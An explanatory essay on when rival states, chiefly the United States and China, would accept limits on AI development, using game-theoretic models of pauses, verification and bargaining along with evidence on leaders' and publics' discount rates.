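# Time preference and expected catch-up: when states accept limits on AI development

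## The question and the basic game

A limit on AI development is an agreement between states to restrict how far or how fast they build more capable AI systems. Rival states have made similar agreements over nuclear weapons, though rarely. The United States and China, which have the most capable AI systems, have discussed AI guardrails but have not announced a limit on development. Whether a state would sign one depends partly on how heavily it discounts the future and whether it expects the gap between the leading and trailing states to close.

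The argument between the United States and China intensified in September 2026 over *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic. Amodei wanted AI companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work could keep up, and wanted governments, including China's, to coordinate on it eventually. He also asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China to preserve the American lead, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Chinese reply was, in effect, that the plan would keep China in second place. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert quoted by Qi (2026) in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, said that when you are ahead and staying ahead gets harder, "you want everyone else to slow down". The American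 government had a similar worry. A few days before the essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

Proposals to slow AI differ in what they require of states. In a pause, states stop research that makes AI systems more capable until an agreed date or condition, but safety research can continue. A cap allows development up to a limit, for instance on the computing power used to train a single model. A ratio is a similar limit that fixes what one state may have as a proportion of what the other has. Amodei's "pacing" is looser than a pause, since companies would keep training models but take more time over each step.

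A verification regime is the set of declarations, inspections and measurements each state uses to check that the other is keeping its word. The most detailed description of one is in Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), summarises it. In the scenario, the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Meanwhile, each declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training runs take place only in audited clusters.

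### The game played once

Suppose two states each choose whether to pause or advance, without seeing the other's choice. There are four possible outcomes. Both may pause (mutual restraint) or both may advance (mutual racing). If only one advances and the other does not respond in time, the first has achieved an unanswered breakout and its rival has paused without gaining anything. The table gives the value of each outcome to a state in Gan's example.

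| | The rival pauses | The rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| The state pauses | Mutual restraint: 2.5 | Restraint while the rival advances: 0.6 |
| The state advances | Unanswered breakout: 3.2 | Mutual racing: 1.0 |

In Gan's example, a state values survival at 1 and sole strategic control, meaning the upper hand that the best AI would bring, at a further 4. If both states pause or both advance, they split control evenly. A catastrophe reduces both values to zero, and its probability is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, while breakout, or advancing while the rival pauses, is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Gan chose these values for illustration and says that no evidence guides the ones for survival and control. The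 argument needs only the order of the payoffs, from highest to lowest: breakout, mutual restraint, mutual racing, and restraint while the rival advances.

Given that order, a state does better by advancing whatever its rival does. If the rival pauses, advancing brings 3.2 and pausing brings 2.5. If the rival advances, advancing brings 1.0 and pausing brings 0.6. Both governments can work this out, so both advance and each gets 1.0, although each would have got 2.5 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Goodwill does not solve it, because even a government that much prefers mutual restraint to a race gains by advancing.

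The weakest part of this ranking is the top. A breakout is the best outcome only if the state that breaks out thinks it can probably control what it builds. Suppose a lone racer in the same example ran a 40 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 20. The breakout would then be worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2, less than mutual restraint. Each state would now want to pause if it expected the other to pause, and to race if it expected the other to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this shift in a contest between a frontrunner and a laggard over superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant tasks. Both race when they rate the cost of losing control low, and both pause without any treaty when they rate it very high. Between these extremes is a region of trust with two stable outcomes, where the result depends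 on what each side expects of the other. The model also has a region in which the frontrunner pauses, because it is likely to win anyway and fears a disaster, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

Monitoring changes the prisoner's dilemma differently, by turning a breakout into a gamble. Gan supposes that inspectors may find a secret advance early enough for the other state to restart its own programme. The cheater then gets the racing value of 1.0 instead of 3.2. The threat to restart is believable because the cheated state gets 1.0 by racing and only 0.6 by waiting. With these values, a 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating no better than compliance, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5, the value of compliance. This threshold is surprisingly low, but it assumes that governments weigh the odds coolly. A state that cheated anyway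 would get away with it about two times in three. Monitoring also costs money, and neither state will pay more for it than it gains from the limit. Mutual racing stays stable even with inspectors, because each side will cheat if it expects the other to.

### Repeated play, shares and promises

States deal with each other for decades, so a single choice may be the wrong model. In repeated play, the same two states face the same choice many times, and each can base its next move on what the other did last. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the values in the table were yearly earnings. A state that broke the limit this year would earn 3.2 instead of 2.5, a gain of 0.7. If its rival responded by racing from then on, the state would earn 1.0 a year instead of 2.5, a loss of 1.5 every year. One year of that loss outweighs the gain from cheating, unless the state counts next year's earnings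 at less than about half their value. The weight of expected later dealings on today's choice is called the shadow of the future, and when it is large enough, two self-interested states can keep a limit that neither would keep in a single round.

Repeating the game helps sustain a limit only if there is a next round. If one breakout gave a state lasting dominance over its rival, the rival could not punish it afterwards, and both states would face the same incentives as in a one-shot game. How closely AI resembles that case is disputed, and this dispute accounts for much of the disagreement about whether limits can last.

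So far the two states have split control evenly, but real limits can divide it unevenly. A pause, for example, freezes whatever gap exists on the day it starts. A state's reservation share is the smallest share of the benefits for which it prefers a limit to continued racing. With Gan's values, mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + 4s) − 0.2 to a state with a share s of control. A state that expects an even race, worth 1.0, should therefore accept any limit that leaves it more than about 8 percent of control. A state that expects to come out of the race with 80 percent needs at least 28 percent. If a pause would leave a lagging state with 20 percent, that state should sign if it expects an even race and refuse if it expects to overtake and end up with 80 percent, even though the danger of racing is the same in both cases.

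In the same illustration, each state would settle for about 42 percent of the control even if it were certain of winning all of it in a race. Two such shares total about 84 percent, so some division would suit both states. They may still fail to agree on one, because a division made today has to hold under the future balance of power.

This is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise not to use its later strength. A leading state might offer the lagging state cheap access to its AI systems in return for staying behind, but the lagging state would have to believe that the offer would still stand once nobody could challenge the leader. A leading state that lets its rival catch up must likewise trust the rival to honour, as an equal, terms that the rival signed as the weaker party. No court can enforce the deal against either state. Inspections help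 less with this problem than with secret cheating, because inspectors can count chips but cannot check what a government will want in ten years.

### Patience and the expectation of catching up

A patient state has a low discount rate, the yearly rate at which it marks down future gains and losses. Patience could make a state value either a lasting agreement or a lasting victory over its rivals, and the discount rate alone does not determine which it will prefer. The theory of repeated games suggests that a patient state should be a good partner, since it has the most to lose by wrecking an agreement that would benefit it for decades. But a lead over rivals can also bring benefits for decades, so a government that cares a great deal about the 2050s may accept heavy losses and real danger now in order to be the dominant state then.

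Expected catch-up, a state's belief about whether and when the gap will close without a limit, can also make a state either more or less willing to sign. A lagging state that expects to draw level within a few years has a strong reason to refuse a pause today and sign later on better terms. But confidence can also make signing less frightening, because a state that trusts its own engineers may think it could recover if the limit collapsed. A state that doubts them may fear that a pause would make its inferiority permanent. A limit that preserves some of the lead looks attractive to a leading state that expects its lead to vanish, and Ma saw this motive behind the American calls to slow down.

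Governments act on their beliefs, which may be wrong. Roussel and colleagues point out that states decide based on how much harm they think losing control of AI would do, whatever the true harm. The same is true of the gap. In September 2026 President Trump said that the United States was leading China, as ABC News reported, while Qi cited a Stanford index that put the difference between the two countries' best models at 2.7 percent. Both can be true, but neither is a forecast of the gap in five years, which a government deciding on a limit would need.

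Besides patience and expected catch-up, money, prestige, distrust and fear of AI also affect whether states accept limits. In Gan's example, each state's payoff is 1.5 higher under mutual restraint than under mutual racing, and 0.6 of that is saved development cost, so a government struggling to pay for the race has a reason to sign apart from safety. Prestige works against signing because it makes being ahead more valuable and a breakout more tempting. Distrust makes any verification regime harder to accept, and may block it if a government thinks foreign inspectors would learn things useful in a war. Fear of AI should favour a limit, and it has reached senior levels in Beijing. The Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned in November 2026 that AI could threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing down, as jacquesthibs notes in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

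## What a state's time horizon is and how it has been measured

The discount rate, r, measures a state's patience as the rate at which it marks down future gains. If the discounting is continuous, like continuously compounded interest, a gain t years away has e^(−rt) times the weight of the same gain today, where e is about 2.718. The weight halves every 0.69/r years, which is about 14 years at a discount rate of 5 percent a year and about 1.4 years at 50 percent. Discounting once a year, by dividing by 1 + r each time, gives half-lives of 14.2 and 1.7 years, which is close enough for arguments about limits.

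The table applies the formula to four rates, as an illustration.

| Yearly discount rate | Half-life of a gain | Weight of a gain 3 years away | Weight of a gain 10 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| 5 percent | 14 years | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 20 percent | 3.5 years | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| 50 percent | 1.4 years | 0.22 | 0.01 |

Discounting shrinks future losses in the same way. Suppose a pause requires a state to give up 10 units of benefit today and prevents a loss of 50 units ten years from now. A state with a 5 percent discount rate counts that loss as about 30 and accepts the pause. A state with a 20 percent rate counts it as about 7 and refuses, even if it fully agrees about the danger.

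A gain of 1 a year forever has a present value of 1/r, where r is the discount rate. That is 20 at a rate of 5 percent and 2 at a rate of 50 percent. A time horizon is a looser idea than a discount rate. It is how far ahead consequences still affect a decision, given both the discount rate and the decision-maker's chance of still being in power when they arrive.

### Four reasons to take less now

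A government may take a small gain now over a bigger one later for any of four reasons. It may prefer the present. Its head may expect to be out of office by the time the bigger gain comes. The rivalry might end first, because one state wins it or because a settlement makes the bargain pointless. Or the government may doubt that the other side will ever deliver. Only the first is impatience in the strict sense, but all four lead to the same choice.

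Steady yearly risks of losing office, of the rivalry ending and of the deal collapsing add to the discount rate. For example, a head of government might discount the future by 3 percent a year only because it is the future, and also face yearly risks of 15 percent of losing office, 5 percent that the rivalry ends and 7 percent that the deal collapses. An observer who saw only the leader's choices would infer a discount rate of 30 percent and a half-life of 2.3 years, though preference for the present accounts for only a tenth of that rate.

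Drafters of a limit can reduce doubt about delivery by including inspections and early benefits, but no treaty clause lowers a president's risk of losing an election. That risk counts in full only for a president who does not care what happens to the country after leaving office, and most presumably care somewhat.

Doubt is the hardest of the four to recognise, because it need not grow with time. Suppose a government believes there is a 50 percent chance that its rival will cheat immediately and no chance that it will cheat later. The government should then halve the value of a gain due next year and of a gain due in ten years. An economist who mistook this for discounting would infer an annual rate of 69 percent from the one-year gain and 7 percent from the ten-year gain.

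Survey answers can confuse impatience with uncertainty about the future. For *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) surveyed the patience of 80,000 people in 76 countries, mainly by asking whether they would rather have money today or more money in a year. In a pilot with about 220 people, some who had lived through high inflation said they would always take the money today, since nobody knew what it would buy in a year. The researchers then told people to assume that prices would not change. Voters seem to reason in a similar way about public policy. In an experiment for *Why do citizens discount the future?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2012) found that people valued policy benefits less when they were delayed, and that much of this came from uncertainty about the long run.

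*Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters* (Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas, 2023) gives further reasons for politicians to doubt long-term policies. Circumstances may change unpredictably before a policy pays off, and the payoff may depend on later office holders with other priorities. Voters may also blame a politician for the immediate costs and never credit that politician for the later benefits. An AI limit has all of these problems, and the last is especially severe because nobody gets credit for a catastrophe that never happens.

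### Patience and beliefs about when AI arrives

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level, such as the level that would settle the contest between two states. Timelines are easy to confuse with discount rates, because both affect how much a distant outcome weighs today. Suppose two heads of government both discount the future at a continuous rate of 20 percent a year. One expects decisive AI in three years and gives the outcome 55 percent of its full weight. The other expects it in twenty years and gives it 2 percent. The outcome weighs about thirty times as much for the first, although both are equally patient.

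A government with a short horizon can therefore still care about AI. A president in the first year of a four-year term who expects decisive AI in three years expects to be in office when it arrives and to live with the result, good or bad. The warning that politicians cannot think past the next election loses much of its force if decisive AI arrives before then.

If decisive AI would end the rivalry, a government that expects it in three years also expects only three more years of dealings with its rival. It therefore gives heavy weight to the prize and very little to the later dealings in which the rival could punish cheating. Greater patience, by contrast, would make it give more weight to both.

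A government that spends heavily on data centres might be patient and expect a slow return, or impatient and expect a quick one. An observer needs separate evidence of when the government expects the return to tell which is true. The difference matters in practice because a new forecast can quickly change a government's expected timelines but not its patience.

### Whose patience counts

"The state's discount rate" is shorthand for the rates of the people who make its decisions, since a state has no feelings about the future. Some cases show how much it matters who those people are.

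Suppose a 75-year-old autocrat who faces no real election has a 4 percent yearly risk of death and otherwise discounts the future at 5 percent a year. The combined rate is 9 percent, which gives a half-life of nearly eight years. The risk of death makes the autocrat less patient, but still far more patient than an elected politician with a 15 percent yearly risk of defeat. Old age alone does not make a ruler desperate and short-sighted, at least until the risk of death gets much higher.

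It is unclear whether people become less patient as they age, and the evidence here comes from the general public rather than from political leaders. Using a regression on their survey data, Falk and colleagues estimate that patience rises slightly until about age 25 and then declines. A 75-year-old scores roughly 0.3 standard deviations below a 45-year-old of the same sex, country and self-rated skill at maths. In *Does age affect the relation between risk and time preferences?*, a study of a large representative sample in France, older people described themselves as less impatient, but age made no significant difference in tasks with real money.

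Research on actual heads of government has measured conflict, so their patience has to be inferred. Michael Horowitz, Rose McDermott and Allan Stam (2005) compared leaders' ages with the record of militarised disputes (threats, displays or uses of force between states). Older leaders were generally more likely to start and escalate disputes, though the pattern varied by regime type. A shrinking time horizon could explain this, but so could experience, confidence or a firmer grip on power, and the correlation does not distinguish between these explanations.

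Mortality may also give an old ruler a reason to want powerful AI sooner. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people now alive count. Superintelligence might greatly extend their lives, so with each year of delay more of them would die before they could benefit. Bostrom concludes that even a high risk of catastrophe can be worth accepting on this view, and that in many versions of the model the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. A ruler of 80 who reasoned this way would object to a ten-year pause much more strongly than a ruler of 50 with the same discount rate. The argument depends on personal gain, so it would not sway a ruler who thought mainly about the country's position in 2060.

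A steady yearly risk of losing office does not describe a president in a last term, who knows the date of departure. Benefits that arrive after that date are worth nothing to a president who cares only about holding power. But a last-term president no longer needs votes and may want to be remembered for a treaty. Theory does not settle which motive is stronger. The other side also has to consider the next president. The United States joined a nuclear deal with Iran in 2015 and left it in 2018 under a new president, so a rival has good reason to discount an American promise, however patient the president who signs it.

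Parties and ministries outlast the people who run them, so they can reasonably plan for a payoff in twenty years. The Chinese Communist Party has governed since 1949, and defence ministries survive most changes of government. But a navy or a weapons laboratory may be very patient about its own budget and capabilities, and that kind of patience does not make a limit on AI development more likely. Also, officials who hope for promotion in two years may not share the organisation's long view.

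Averaging everyone's rates would be a mistake, because some of these people can block a limit alone. In the United States, for example, a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Suppose a limit costs 1 today and brings 0.3 a year for as long as it lasts. Those benefits are worth 6 to a ministry that discounts at 5 percent, 1.5 to a head of government at 20 percent and 0.6 to a legislature at 50 percent. The legislature would vote the limit down, although a state that discounted at the average rate, 25 percent, would value the benefits at 1.2 and sign. The rate that matters can also change over the life of a limit, because the head of government negotiates it, the legislature ratifies it, and ministries and companies then have to comply for years.

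### Experiments on policymakers

*Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation* (Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues, 2014) reports the experiment closest to the question of when states accept limits. The researchers compared 509 students with 92 Americans experienced in policy and trade, including former members of Congress, trade negotiators and senior executives. Each participant made twenty choices between $100 within 30 days and a larger sum within 60 days, and the researchers paid out on a few of the answers, chosen by lottery. They measured patience by how many times a person chose to wait. Participants also read about a trade agreement and said how likely they would be to join it.

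The policy elites were clearly more patient than the students. Patience had no appreciable effect on willingness to join the agreement in either group, although the researchers had predicted that patient people would be more willing. A formal enforcement mechanism raised students' stated likelihood of joining by about 5 percentage points. Strategic reasoning had a larger effect, about 11 points. The researchers measured it with a game in which players try to guess a fraction of the average guess, so playing well requires thinking about what the others are thinking.

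Patient students did want to invite more countries to the negotiations, accepting slower talks in return for a bigger agreement. The effect was small. On a four-category scale, the most patient students chose about a third of a category higher than the least patient, and patience explained about 1 percent of the differences in students' answers.

Hafner-Burton and colleagues plausibly suggest that patience may have failed to predict joining because their description of the agreement did not say that all the benefits would come late. A trade agreement also differs from an AI limit in that nobody expects one partner to overtake the other permanently by cheating on tariffs. The elites were a convenience sample recruited through professional contacts, and only about one in five of those approached took part. Still, the study is direct evidence against the expectation that patient officials will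 sign more treaties.

The small sums involved are a bigger obstacle to applying the results to states. A large group of students preferred $100 now to a payment thirty days later until the later payment passed $110. That implies a discount rate of roughly 116 percent a year, with a half-life of about seven months. A government that discounted at that rate would not order submarines, which take years to build. People who want $100 now may be short of cash or unwilling to keep track of a small debt, and neither motive has much to do with how they would value a strategic lead.

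Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, came closer to real decisions by asking sitting members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel about public money. The politicians could choose $10 million for a community centre built within six months, or wait two years for a larger budget, which rose in steps from $11 million to $25 million. Citizens in the same countries answered the same question. The average amount at which people first agreed to wait was $14.31 million for 211 politicians and $14.63 million for 1,538 citizens (*Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*).

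Those answers imply discount rates of about 24 percent a year for the politicians and 25 percent for the citizens. Both are probably a little too high, since the offers rose in jumps and some people would have accepted an amount in between. The two averages are almost the same on this measure, although the article's abstract describes politicians' time preferences as "distinct". The differences between countries are larger, with Israeli politicians requiring $16.64 million on average and Belgian ones $14.03 million. Israelis might be less patient, or they might have less trust that a promise would be kept through two years of Israeli politics, and the question cannot distinguish the two.

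Many people also answered inconsistently. The averages exclude about three in ten of the politicians who answered and half of the citizens, which suggests that many people have no stable discount rate. Some participants saw a version of the question that mentioned an election. The politicians' average was $14.65 million with the mention and $14.00 million without it. Theories of electoral short-sightedness predict a difference in that direction, but this one was too small to distinguish from chance.

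The 2023 study by Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas tested the effect of elections more rigorously, with more than 1,500 local politicians in Canada over three years. Each imagined a major bridge in very poor repair. The council could patch it in a few months and get ten more years out of it, or build a new one that would take five years, disrupt traffic throughout and last at least sixty years. In each year of the study, a majority chose the new bridge. When the researchers described the traffic problems more vividly, support fell by about 12 percentage points. The time left until the next election made no detectable difference.

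Politicians' beliefs about voters did matter. Those who thought voters focus on the short term were 16 percentage points less likely to choose the new bridge than those who thought voters look further ahead. So the discount rate a politician acts on may partly reflect a guess about voters' discount rates. This suggests that a head of government might refuse a costly pause in AI development because they believe voters focus on the short term, and that this belief might be wrong.

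It is uncertain how far these findings apply to heads of government. Canadian local politicians usually win re-election, so an approaching vote may not worry them, and the researchers measured the distance to an election in years, which could miss panic in the final weeks. Building a bridge also doesn't involve competing with a rival. The evidence does not support the idea that elections make politicians short-sighted in general, but it leaves open how a president with a year to go would treat a deal with a competitor.

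### Are some countries more patient?

The survey by Falk and colleagues is the best source for comparing whole populations. In 2012 interviewers asked representative samples in each country to choose between a payment today and a larger one in 12 months. In Germany, the first choice was between 100 euros today and 154 euros in a year. The next question raised the later payment to 185 euros for people who took the money today and lowered it to 125 for people who chose to wait. After five such questions, the researchers had a good estimate of the later payment at which each person would switch. They scaled the sums to local incomes. These choices made up 71 percent of the patience score, and people's ratings of their own willingness to give up something today for a later benefit made up the other 29 percent.

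The ten most patient countries were all in Western Europe or the English-speaking world, which does not fit the common idea that Asian societies take a longer view than Western ones. In the ranking published as Science Focus' *Top 10*, Sweden came first, at 1.07 standard deviations above the world average, and the United States third, at 0.81. China, with 2,574 respondents, was not in the top ten. The average for the thirteen countries of South and East Asia was almost exactly the world average.

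The psychologist Geert Hofstede's well-known index of "long-term orientation" rates Asian and Eastern European countries as considerably more patient than the survey does. Falk and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.44 between the two measures across 56 countries. Hofstede's data came mainly from IBM employees, and his index mixes thrift and persistence with how much people value doing a service to a friend and how proud they are of their country. A direct choice between money now and money later is a better measure of time preference, although Hofstede's index may capture attitudes to the past and to duty that the money question misses.

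Nationality explains only 13.5 percent of the variation in patience in the survey. The rest is variation among people in the same country, and Falk and colleagues argue that measurement error is unlikely to account for it. A head of government's nationality is therefore a poor guide to their patience. Countries with more patient populations are also much richer on average, but the survey cannot show whether patience made them rich or wealth made it easier to wait.

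A patient public does not guarantee a patient government either. The American public is among the most patient in the world, but most Americans do not describe their government as among the most far-sighted. This is partly because officials differ from the people who put them in office, and partly because of the rules they act under. *Elite Decisionmaking and International Law* similarly argues that studies of ordinary people are a shaky basis for claims about elite decisions.

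Political institutions may affect a state's time horizon more than national character does. Vermassen (2023) compared 36 democracies and found that consensus systems, which share power among several parties and institutions, tend to be less biased towards the present than majoritarian ones, where the winner governs more or less alone. Belgium was an exception, a consensus democracy that did worse than similar countries. Because the comparison covers only democracies, it can't test the most common claim about time horizons and AI, that one-party rule lets China plan for decades while the United States plans from one election to the next.

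There is little good evidence for or against the claim that authoritarian governments plan better. *Why we need to reinvent democracy for the long term*, a commentary in Nairobi Law Monthly, denies it and points out that Sweden generates almost 60 percent of its electricity from renewable sources, compared with 26 percent in China. But Sweden has many rivers and a small population, so the comparison proves very little. China's five-year plans are also weak evidence, since they show that the government writes plans but not how much it would give up today for a benefit in 2045. A proper test would compare the choices of democratic and authoritarian governments facing similar options, delays and chances of success. Without such a test, a negotiator who assumes that Beijing is patient or that Washington is not is mostly guessing.

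### Time horizons between great powers

Historians and political scientists have tried to study time horizons at the level of governments, where limits are decided. In *Over the Horizon* (2017), the political scientist David Edelstein argues that established great powers often cooperate with the rising states that will later threaten them because the threat is distant and uncertain, while the benefits of trade and cooperation arrive now. An established power with a short horizon takes the benefits and puts off dealing with the threat. A rising power with a long horizon is willing to cooperate because every quiet year makes it stronger. Competition intensifies when the established power starts to give more weight to the long run, often after the rising state's intentions have come to look clearer and worse.

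Edelstein studies cases that include the rise of Germany and of the United States in the late nineteenth century and the beginning of the Cold War. Historical cases have an advantage over experiments with $100 because they involve heads of government deciding about power. But nobody asked these leaders to choose between a payment today and a larger one next year, so historians have to infer their horizons from letters, speeches and decisions. This can lead to circular reasoning, where a historian infers a short horizon from a government's cooperation and then uses the short horizon to explain the cooperation. The best protection against this is evidence from before the decision, such as internal forecasts of the rival's strength in twenty years.

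In his account, an established power cooperates when its time horizon is short and turns hostile as its horizon lengthens, which also undercuts the assumption that patience makes a state easier to deal with. A state leading in AI with a short horizon might therefore accept a limit that saves money or calms voters this year, and pay little attention to whether the lagging state is using the time to catch up.

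## How patience helps states keep a limit and delays agreeing on one

Edelstein's history conflicts with an older, more hopeful idea about patience. In the 1980s several political scientists asked how states could cooperate when no world government enforces their promises. Their answer, cooperation theory, relied on the shadow of the future, meaning the weight states give to their later dealings with each other. Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane's *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985) lists it as one of three main influences on cooperation, along with how far states' interests overlap and how many states take part. It works through reciprocity, as in the strategy tit for tat, where a player cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod (2000) explains that even egoists can cooperate this way because they do not know when the game will end. If they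 knew which round was last, both would cheat in it, so neither would have anything to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the start.

Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, suggested ways to lengthen the shadow of the future. Keohane, in *After Hegemony*, argued that international institutions can do this by bringing governments together regularly over a set of linked issues. Based on cooperation theory alone, two patient states with good inspections should have little trouble agreeing on a limit.

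In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon accepted that patience helps states keep an agreement, but argued that it can also stop them from reaching one. The repeated prisoner's dilemma describes how states stick to a deal they have already chosen. They must first choose one, and there are nearly always several that both would prefer to no deal. A cap on AI training could be set at many levels and start this year or in three years, and each state would rank those options differently. Fearon therefore models a bargaining phase followed by an enforcement phase, and the same discount rate has opposite effects in the two.

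### Keeping a deal

In the enforcement problem, cooperation creates a benefit of 1 a year, and a deal z gives state 1 a share z and state 2 a share 1 − z. A state that cheats while the other complies gets a larger amount, a > 1, each year, and its victim loses b each year. If both cheat, which for AI would mean an open race, state 1 loses c1 a year and state 2 loses c2. Both states have the discount rate r. The detection lag, Δ, is the time a state needs to notice that the other has cheated and to respond. For an AI limit, that would include the time needed to find a hidden training run and to restart a paused programme.

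Fearon assumes a harsh punishment, called a grim trigger, in which both states race forever once either sees the other cheat. He chose it for convenience and says none of the main results depend on it.

State 1 then compares two streams of payoffs. If it complies, it gets z a year forever, which is worth z/r today. If it cheats, it gets a each year until the lag runs out and loses c1 each year after that. The weight of a payoff that arrives when the lag runs out is e^(−rΔ), so cheating is worth

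[a(1 − e^(−rΔ)) − c1·e^(−rΔ)] / r

State 1 complies if z/r is at least as large as this. Multiplying both sides by r, collecting the terms in e^(−rΔ) and taking logarithms gives rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c1)/(a − z)]. State 2 faces the same comparison with 1 − z in place of z and c2 in place of c1. Since either state can wreck the deal alone, the deal is enforceable only if the smaller of the two bounds holds:

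rΔ ≤ min{ ln[(a + c1)/(a − z)], ln[(a + c2)/(a − 1 + z)] }

The discount rate and the detection lag matter only through their product, so halving one helps exactly as much as halving the other. More patient states can therefore manage with slower inspections. A deal is easier to enforce the more states lose by racing and the less they gain by cheating. The victim's loss, b, has no effect because it does not change the temptation to cheat.

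For example, let a = 1.5 and c1 = c2 = 0.5, and take a deal that gives state 1 a share of 0.6 and state 2 a share of 0.4. State 1's bound on rΔ is ln(2/0.9), about 0.80, and state 2's is ln(2/1.1), about 0.60. State 2 is more tempted to break the deal because its share is smaller, so the deal survives only if rΔ is at most about 0.60. The states could tolerate a detection lag of about six years at a discount rate of 10 percent, but only about 14 months at 50 percent.

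Lopsided deals are harder to keep for this reason. When racing would hurt both states equally, an even split is the easiest deal to enforce. A state that suffers more from racing will accept a smaller share because its alternative is worse. Patience also makes more splits enforceable, which gives states more to argue about. With the same numbers and a detection lag of two years, states that discount the future at 50 percent would each need a share of about 0.76 to comply, so no split would satisfy both. At 10 percent, every split is enforceable.

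### Holding out for a better deal

Suppose that only two deals are available, x and y, and both are enforceable. State 1 prefers x because it gets the larger share under that deal, and state 2 prefers y for the same reason. Fearon models the bargaining as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give way. Racing harms both states every month they wait, and the state that gives way first gets its less preferred deal.

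A state that outlasts its rival gets the better deal instead of the worse one in every future year, a gain worth (x − y)/r today. If its share is x = 0.6 under the better deal and y = 0.4 under the worse one, the gain is worth 2 at a discount rate r of 10 percent and 10 at a rate of 2 percent. Patience hardly changes what a state loses by waiting. Each year it holds out, it loses the 0.4 it would have had under the worse deal and another 0.5 from racing, 0.9 in total.

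In equilibrium neither side knows when the other will give way, but each knows how likely it is at any moment. That likelihood has to make waiting exactly as good as conceding. If it were higher, the other side would wait for certain. If it were lower, the other side would give up at once. At a 10 percent discount rate, a prize of 2 and a waiting cost of 0.9 a year mean that each state must concede at a rate of 0.45 a year. Together they concede at a rate of 0.9 a year, and the average wait is 1/0.9, or about 1.1 years. The general formula is

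expected delay = (x − y) / ( r[1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)] )

As r falls towards zero, the expected delay grows without limit. The table applies both formulas to the same illustration.

| Discount rate | Longest tolerable detection lag | Value of winning the better deal | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | about 30 years | 10 | 5.6 years |
| 10 percent | about 6 years | 2 | 1.1 years |
| 50 percent | about 1.2 years | 0.4 | 0.2 years |

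Patience makes a deal easier to keep but delays agreement. Which pair of states does best depends on how good the inspections are. If detection takes three years, the states that discount at 50 percent cannot keep either deal and have no reason to negotiate seriously. The states that discount at 2 percent can easily keep a deal but may spend years reaching it, with about a one in six chance that talks last more than a decade. A pair that discounted at just under 20 percent would be barely patient enough to comply and would agree in about seven months on average.

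By its own valuation, each state loses a fifth of the value of a deal by holding out, whatever the discount rate. In this equilibrium, holding out is worth the same as conceding on the first day, 0.4 a year, while tossing a coin between the two deals at the start would have been worth 0.5 a year on average. But patient states take longer to reach a limit. At a discount rate of 2 percent, five and a half years of racing pass before the limit starts, and AI systems improve throughout. People who care mainly about the danger of the race should therefore worry more about a stalemate between patient governments than those governments do.

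The formula gives the average delay when neither side gives way at the start. Other equilibria have some chance of an immediate concession, so their average delay is shorter. Fearon's own example has much higher costs of racing, so that winning improves on the worse deal by only 20 percent. At a 10 percent discount rate, even the most wasteful equilibrium then produces agreement within a year about 63 percent of the time. The model predicts that a long shadow of the future will cause costly standoffs in some cases, including some where cooperation theory would expect quick cooperation.

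In this version of the model, each state's rate of conceding depends on the other's costs, because in equilibrium that rate must keep the other state indifferent between conceding and holding out. If racing became more costly for state 1, state 2 would concede faster, which is hard to believe as a description of diplomacy. This problem disappears in a second version, in which each state knows its own cost of racing but not its rival's. There, the state with the lower cost holds out longer and gets the deal it prefers, because waiting convinces its rival that its cost is low.

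The delay in this second version is still proportional to 1/r. Fearon puts the average at about 1/r years, or ten years at a discount rate of 10 percent. But that is the average time at which the more stubborn state would have given up. The states agree when the less stubborn one gives up, and under the strategy he derives, that takes about 0.31/r years on average, or three years at 10 percent. This error does not affect his conclusion about patience.

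### How much depends on the assumptions

Fearon calls the restriction to two deals probably the most restrictive assumption in the model. Governments can usually propose a compromise between the two. If the two rivals in the illustration narrowed their demands from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.55 and 0.45, the expected delay at a 2 percent discount rate would fall from 5.6 years to 2.6. He keeps the assumption partly because international bargaining often looks like a standoff, and partly because making a new offer can be hard for a head of government who first has to win over ministries and interest groups at home.

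In some economic models where offers can take any value, patience does not delay agreement. In the best known, by Ariel Rubinstein, two sides take turns proposing how to divide a benefit, and each knows exactly how the other values it. They agree immediately whatever their discount rate, because both can work out where the bargaining would end. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) notes that many models with a fixed number of rounds also produce no delay, although real negotiations often drag on. It produces delay by assuming that bargainers lose track of how many rounds remain.

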